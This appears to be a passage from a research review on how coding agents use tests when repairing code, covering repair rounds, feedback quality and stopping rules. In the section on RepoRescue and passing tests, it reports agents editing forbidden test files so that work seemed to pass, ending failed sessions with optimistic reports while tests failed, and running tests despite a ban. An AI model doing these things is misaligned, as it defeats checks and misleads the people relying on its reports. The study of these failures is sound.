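| | Model alone | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests broken | 562 (6.1%) | 799 (9.9%) | 155 (1.8%) |
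| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map reduced the share of broken tests by 70%, but the resolve rate also fell by two points. With only 100 issues, a difference of two issues could easily be chance. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the model held back more patches when the map showed a risk, but it held back almost as many when it had only the test-first instructions and no map.

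The 70% reduction amounts to 407 fewer broken tests, and 390 of those come from two issues in the astronomy library Astropy. On one, the model broke all 322 working tests without the map and 12 with it. On the other, it broke all 80 without the map and produced no patch with it, so it broke none. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall. The map may have prevented a few very damaging patches, but these results give no evidence that it makes an ordinary patch less likely to have side effects.

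The harm from the test-first instructions is uncertain for the same reason. Four patches caused 683 of the 799 broken tests in that version, and on two of those four issues the model alone had produced no patch to compare. Alonso and colleagues think the longer instructions led this small model to attempt more ambitious changes and left less room in its context for the code. Larger models might not have that problem. In a second test, with a different small model and 25 issues, neither version broke any tests, and the map raised the number of issues resolved from six to eight.

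Alonso and colleagues also report that no patch in the larger test both resolved its issue and broke a working test. This overlap would be zero by definition if they counted resolved issues using SWE-bench's standard verdict, which requires the pass-to-pass tests to pass. Otherwise, the result would suggest that most side effects come from repairs that were wrong anyway, and that the tuple patch, which repairs train.py and breaks evaluate.py, is an unusual kind of failure. Finding the right repair would then be the best protection against side effects, and localisation could help indirectly.

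Choosing the right tests matters because agents already run many tests. In BOBA, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Yet 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their own request, close to the 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents test what they wrote rather than what was requested.

A map can list only the tests a project has, and a tool that reads code without running it will miss some connections, such as a call to a function that the program chooses by name at runtime. If nobody had written a test for evaluate.py, TDAD could not warn an agent that the tuple would break that file, although a plain search for `load_batch` would still find the call.

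## How many rounds help, and when to stop

When a patch fails its tests, an agent usually tries again. Each round uses time and tokens, so another is worthwhile only if it is likely to give the model new information.

The new information is often just the next error. A Python script stops at its first uncaught exception, which can hide others. Suppose train.py had a seventh line, `print("images:", len(labels))`. The name `labels` exists only inside `load_batch`, so this line would raise a `NameError`, but running the program would reveal it only after the model had fixed the crash on line 6.

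Another round can also make things worse. The model may repeat a repair that has already failed, or undo one that worked. Old error messages and rejected patches fill its context, which leaves less room for the code.

According to *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), an early system called Self-Debug showed that language models could repair their own code when given the results of running it. Olausson and colleagues then found that this kind of repair helped GPT-4 substantially, but that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

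### Most of the gain comes from the first two rounds

Arimbur tested seven newer models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two standard sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When a function failed its tests, the model received its previous attempt and the error message, for up to four repair rounds. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

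Adding up the seven models' results on HumanEval gives the chance that a round repairs a function that is still broken:

| Repair round | Functions still broken | Repaired in this round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

Earlier rounds repair the easier functions, so the decline does not mean that a model gets worse at repairing any particular function. But another round can help only with the functions that remain, and by the fourth round very few of them are worth another attempt. The first round's results may also be slightly inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting its code, and some of its repairs may have corrected only the format.

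Models that reason at length before answering seem to benefit from more rounds. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, allowed ten attempts at each of the 32 programming puzzles that four models had failed most often. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped improving after one or two rounds, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept finding solutions in later rounds. Because these were puzzles the models had already failed, a fresh attempt without feedback would probably have solved some of them too.

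### Crashes are easier to repair than wrong results

Both studies also recorded how often models repaired each kind of error:

| Error | Arimbur: function eventually passes | Zhang and Kothari: next attempt passes more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 77% | – |
| Syntax or compile error | 66% | 88% (Java) |
| Exception while running | – | 83% (Python), 24% (Java) |
| Wrong result | 45% | 34% (Python), 35% (Java) |
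| Too slow | – | 19% (Python), 21% (Java) |

The two columns use different definitions of success, so only the order within each column is informative. The low figure for Java exceptions comes from only 17 cases, ten of them from GPT-4.1-mini, which repaired none of those ten.

A message about an undefined name contains the name, which is often enough to fix the error. A failed assertion may show only that the result was wrong, so the model has to work out why. The reasoning models were much better at this. After a wrong result, their next attempt passed more tests 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 24% to 31% for the other two models.

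Slow programs were the hardest to fix. On one puzzle, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's attempts passed more than 99% of the tests but exceeded the time limit. None of its revisions made the algorithm fast enough.

As the rounds go on, wrong results make up more of the remaining errors. A bad repair can also turn an easy error into a hard one, as the type check in model.py does when it replaces a crash with a wrong result.

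### Good feedback helps, but bad advice can hurt

The number of rounds matters less if each one gives the model better information. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 572 faulty Python functions and varied only the feedback. These are the average shares of functions repaired in one round:

| Feedback | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Test results, a code checker's output and expert advice together | 63.6% |
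| Expert advice, from a model that has seen the correct solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Only a statement that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| A code checker's output | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that has not seen the solution | 48.8% |

Test results helped, as they did when Smytzek and colleagues added them to bug reports. Advice from a model that had not been given the solution did worse than a bare statement that the code was wrong, though the two did about equally well on the benchmark's 178 real bugs. The adviser was GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than most of the models it advised, so this is not strong evidence against a separate diagnosis step.

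One of the faulty programs passed too many arguments to a function, an error similar to the mismatches that occur between files. The traceback from a failing test identified the mismatch, and the repairing model removed the extra argument. The code checker reported only that some arguments were unused, and the repairing model left the faulty call in place. With advice from the model that had not seen the solution, the repairing model wrote a more complicated version with the same error.

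Each additional round helped less, even with good feedback. Given test results on the real bugs, DeepSeek-R1 had repaired 68.2% of them after one round, 73.4% after two and 75.7% after three.

Test results describe a failure but may not identify the faulty line. *FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds a guess at which line is wrong. A small neural network, trained on 10,504 faulty programs, ranks the lines by how likely they are to be faulty. It uses the code and the probabilities that the language model assigned to each piece of it while writing, since models tend to be less certain when they make mistakes.

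For up to five rounds, FLARE asks the model to revise the program, giving it the test results and one suspicious line. It can try only the top line, or make a separate attempt for each of the top ten and keep the one that passes the most tests. Yao and colleagues used separate hidden tests for the final score. These are GPT-4o-mini's results on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks:

| Information in the request | One attempt per round | Ten attempts per round |
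|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Suspicious line | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| Both | 58.5% | 69.7% |

This comparison isolates localisation better than AutoP2C's experiments did, because the first and last rows differ only in whether the request includes the line. With one attempt per round, including the line added 4.7 points. But these are short, single-file programs, and the model could not investigate them as a coding agent can.

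Asking the model to find the cause of an error can help even without extra information. Arimbur compared a plain request for a correction with one that asked the model to interpret the error, identify its root cause and then repair it. After two rounds, Llama 3.3 70B had gained 12.2 points with the longer request and 6.7 with the plain one. Some of that difference is probably noise, because the model's first attempts, made before either request, varied by three points between runs.

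### Remembering failures and going back

A model that receives only the latest error can easily keep trying fixes without making progress. Llama 4 Maverick's five attempts at one HumanEval problem produced, in order, a wrong result, an undefined name, two more wrong results and a timeout.

TraceCoder, which uses three agents to print values, diagnose the failure and repair it, has two protections against this. The first is a memory that stores the repair plan, the resulting code, the error and the number of tests passed after each failed attempt. The diagnosing agent must read this record and work out why the earlier plans failed before it proposes another.

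The second protection is a rollback to the best version so far, which depends on how many tests the new version passes:

- If it passes more tests than the best version, it becomes the new best version.
- If it passes the same number, TraceCoder continues from the new version but counts the attempt as one without progress.
- If it passes fewer tests than both the best version and the previous attempt, TraceCoder returns to the best version.

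TraceCoder stops after a set number of attempts without progress, or after five repairs in total.

Huang and colleagues tested both protections on BigCodeBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full system solved 89.0% of the tasks, compared with 86.8% without the memory, 84.6% without the rollback and 84.4% without either. So the memory added about two points when TraceCoder could go back to a better version, and almost nothing when it could not. The loop as a whole added much more, since the model solved only 53.8% in a single pass. The same tests guided the repairs and determined the score, which probably makes all the figures for the loop too high.

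Counting passing tests also misses an important kind of damage, where a patch fixes one test but breaks another. At the start, the day-and-night program passes one of its two tests, the one for evaluate.py. After the patch that makes `load_batch` return a tuple, it passes only the one for train.py. The count is unchanged, so TraceCoder would continue from the patched version. To detect the regression, it would have to compare which tests pass.

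When repeated repairs are failing, another option is to start again from scratch. Arimbur compared up to five attempts with feedback to five independent attempts without it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the independent attempts solved slightly more of the HumanEval problems, 79.9% compared with 76.8%. With three stronger models, repair did as well or better and used 39% to 54% fewer tokens. Fresh attempts therefore seem most useful when the model is weak or feedback has stopped producing improvements.

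### Repairing bugs without running the program

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, asked what happens if agents get no rounds. They first examined 7,745 public records of four agents and 12 models working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 ran them only twice, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 ran them almost 19 times.

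To find out whether the runs helped, Lin, Zhu and colleagues then had three agents attempt 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent did every task under five sets of instructions, which makes 3,000 repairs in total. When the instructions forbade running the program, the libraries it needed were also missing. The agents could still read and search all the code. The table gives the number of tasks resolved, out of 200:

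| Instructions | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test runs | 127 | 147 | 20 |
| A budget of one run | 125 | 140 | 31 |
| A budget of three runs | 127 | 142 | 18 |
| Unlimited runs, but consider the cost | 130 | 142 | 22 |
| Unlimited runs | 131 | 148 | 20 |

Forbidding execution lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Of 400 pairs of repairs, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex saved much less.

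These results do not prove that execution makes no difference, and preventing it could quite possibly lower the success rate by a few points. With 100 tasks in each comparison, Lin, Zhu and colleagues could establish that the two conditions were within five points of each other only for Codex on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code also sometimes ran tests despite the ban, starting about 0.8 test runs per task, and about half of those runs gave a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code resolved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

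Running the program did little to help the commercial agents find the right file. On the tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way, which is expected because a patch that never touches a correct file will rarely succeed. The tasks they failed both ways are more informative. On those, they still edited a correct file about 85% to 91% of the time, and execution changed the share by less than two points.

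One reason may be that many runs produce nothing useful. On the tasks that Claude Code solved either way, it often ran code to reproduce the bug before making its first edit. Only 49% of these runs produced something that could help locate the bug, such as a traceback. The others failed because of the environment, timed out or printed nothing relevant.

Execution did not appear to be more useful for complicated bugs, though the sample was small. Thirteen of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified had fixes that changed at least four separate places. Claude Code resolved six of them without execution and three with it.

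The small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instead did best with a budget of one test run, resolving 31 tasks compared with 20 when it had no limit. Lin, Zhu and colleagues suggest that test output filled its limited context, since it often produced no patch when it had unlimited runs. But when told it had one run, the model still started 11 to 13 per task, about as many as when it had no limit. The instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model edit the code sooner.

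### Why execution matters more for new programs

These results are hard to reconcile with the gains from running code when models write whole repositories, such as GPT-5's gain of about 20 points with LiveCoder. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

A SWE-bench task starts with a program that mostly works and a description of what is wrong. The fix is usually small, and the model can learn from the working code around it. A model writing a new repository has no such code, and a single bad import can stop every test. Predicting such failures by reading the code is much harder than finding one mistake in a program that people have used for years.

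The SWE-bench projects are also well known, so models may already know how they work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues argue that memorisation is not the main explanation, because an agent's patches with and without execution were identical in only 1% to 24% of cases, and the open model's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. Neither point rules out memorisation. A model can remember how a project works without reproducing a patch, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the 2023 benchmark, so their fixes were already public before SWE-bench Verified appeared.

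The setups also differ in whether the model has access to the tests that decide its score. SWE-bench agents choose which tests to run but never see the deciding ones, while LiveCoder and the basic loop on LEGO-REPO had access to them. *Turning the Tide* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such tests can help in a single round. Its benchmark has 1,888 tasks in six languages, each a small repository of about eight files. A model that fails the tests gets one chance to correct its code. This raised o4-mini's score from 14.0% to 40.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 11.8% to 37.1%. These gains are probably larger than usual because the researchers removed tasks that strong models found easy, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

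No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. For an agent deciding when to stop, the difference between its own tests and the tests that determine success matters most.

### A passing test can end the loop too early

The commercial agents' failed repairs had often passed the agents' own tests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and in which it ran tests after editing. At least one of the agent's own test runs passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. Another round with the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

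An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test. For *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 193 Python repositories whose tests passed with old versions of Python or its libraries but failed with current ones. Agents had to update the code so that the original tests passed again, and were told not to edit the tests.

Claude Code, running with four different models, seemed to succeed on 36.8% to 51.3% of the repositories. When the researchers undid its forbidden edits to test files and reran the tests, its success rates fell to between 19.7% and 24.4%. Depending on the model, 38% to 53% of the apparent successes had needed those edits. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the figure was only 4%.

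About 90% of these test edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an abandoned testing library with a current one. The rest skipped tests or weakened what they checked. The agents could often repair a repository without such edits. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues blocked test edits during the session, Claude Code with Kimi K2.5 still repaired 41.5% of the repositories, compared with 22.8% when they allowed the edits and removed them afterwards.

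A repaired project can pass its original, unedited tests and still not work. Lin, Zhou and colleagues examined 34 abandoned Python projects that passed their original tests after repair. Only 22 worked in realistic use, and a search for further bugs found that the repairs had broken something in five of those 22. Some of the new problems came from code that catches every exception, a broader version of the type check in `loss`.

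The records of failed sessions suggest that agents are poor judges of when to stop. After correcting for errors in an automatic detector, the researchers estimated that 32% to 76% of failed sessions, depending on the system, ended with an optimistic message even though tests were visibly failing. Failed sessions were also 29% to 58% longer than successful ones. In 30% of failed sessions, the agent had either reached a clean test run at some point or lost at least a fifth of the passing tests from its best version. Some of these agents needed to return to an earlier version rather than simply continue.

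### Unfinished repairs affect the next change

If an agent stops too early, whoever works on the program next has to deal with the problem. The October 2026 study *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* measured this effect with 100 chains of three real changes to Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier code. Five coding systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Hidden tests checked the new change and everything from earlier in the chain.

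Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new changes when they started from their own code. The difference was larger when the earlier tests also had to pass, with success falling from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Nearly all of this loss came from requirements that the agents had failed to meet earlier. In 68% of cases, the inherited code already failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of the changes built on such code ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% of the same changes built on the developers' code. That comparison is partly unfair, since nobody told the agents about the old failures or asked for repairs. But the agents also completed the new change itself 7.6 percentage points less often.

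In one chain of tasks from a library that reads diffs, Claude Code's first change split the input into lines and failed the hidden tests. Claude Code solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed again.

When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. On these changes, agents succeeded 54.3% of the time with the developers' code and 56.6% with their own, a difference small enough to be chance. Working code written by agents was apparently no harder to build on than the developers' code. This is a good reason to spend another round on an unmet requirement, even if the program already runs.

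### A stopping rule

AutoP2C's loop ends when a run produces no error. The evidence supports a stricter condition for success and an earlier one for giving up:

```
best = code
misses = 0
while best fails a required test and misses < 2:
    new = correct(best, test results, failed attempts)
    if new passes more required tests and breaks none:
        best = new
        misses = 0
    else:
        add new and its errors to failed attempts
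        misses = misses + 1
return best
```

The required tests are those for the requested behaviour, plus every test that passed at the start. The developer or a separate agent should choose them before the first repair, and the repairing agent should not be able to edit them. For the day-and-night program, the tests for train.py and evaluate.py would be enough to reject both the type check and the tuple. Running every test in every round can be slow, so an agent could run the failing test first and the others only if that one passes.

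The record of failed attempts is necessary because a good repair can look like a failure. If train.py had the extra line with the undefined name, correcting line 5 would only replace the `TypeError` with a `NameError`. No additional test would pass, so the loop would discard the correction. But the next attempt would start with both the discarded code and the new error, so the model could repair the two lines together. This is also a reason not to stop after one failed attempt.

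The limit of two misses is the least certain part. It fits the results for short functions, where the first two repair rounds produced most of the gain, but a reasoning model might benefit from a few more. A fixed limit on total rounds would be harder to defend, because large packages in LEGO-REPO can need many separate repairs and the average score there was still rising between five and eight rounds. Resetting the count after each success allows for this, although a developer may still want an overall limit on cost.

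After two failed patches, the agent should change its approach before trying another. It could print the values that led to the failure, or start again without the old context. If that fails too, it should return its best version with a list of the tests that still fail. Nobody has measured how much such a list would help the next agent, but an agent is unlikely to repair failures that are missing from its context.
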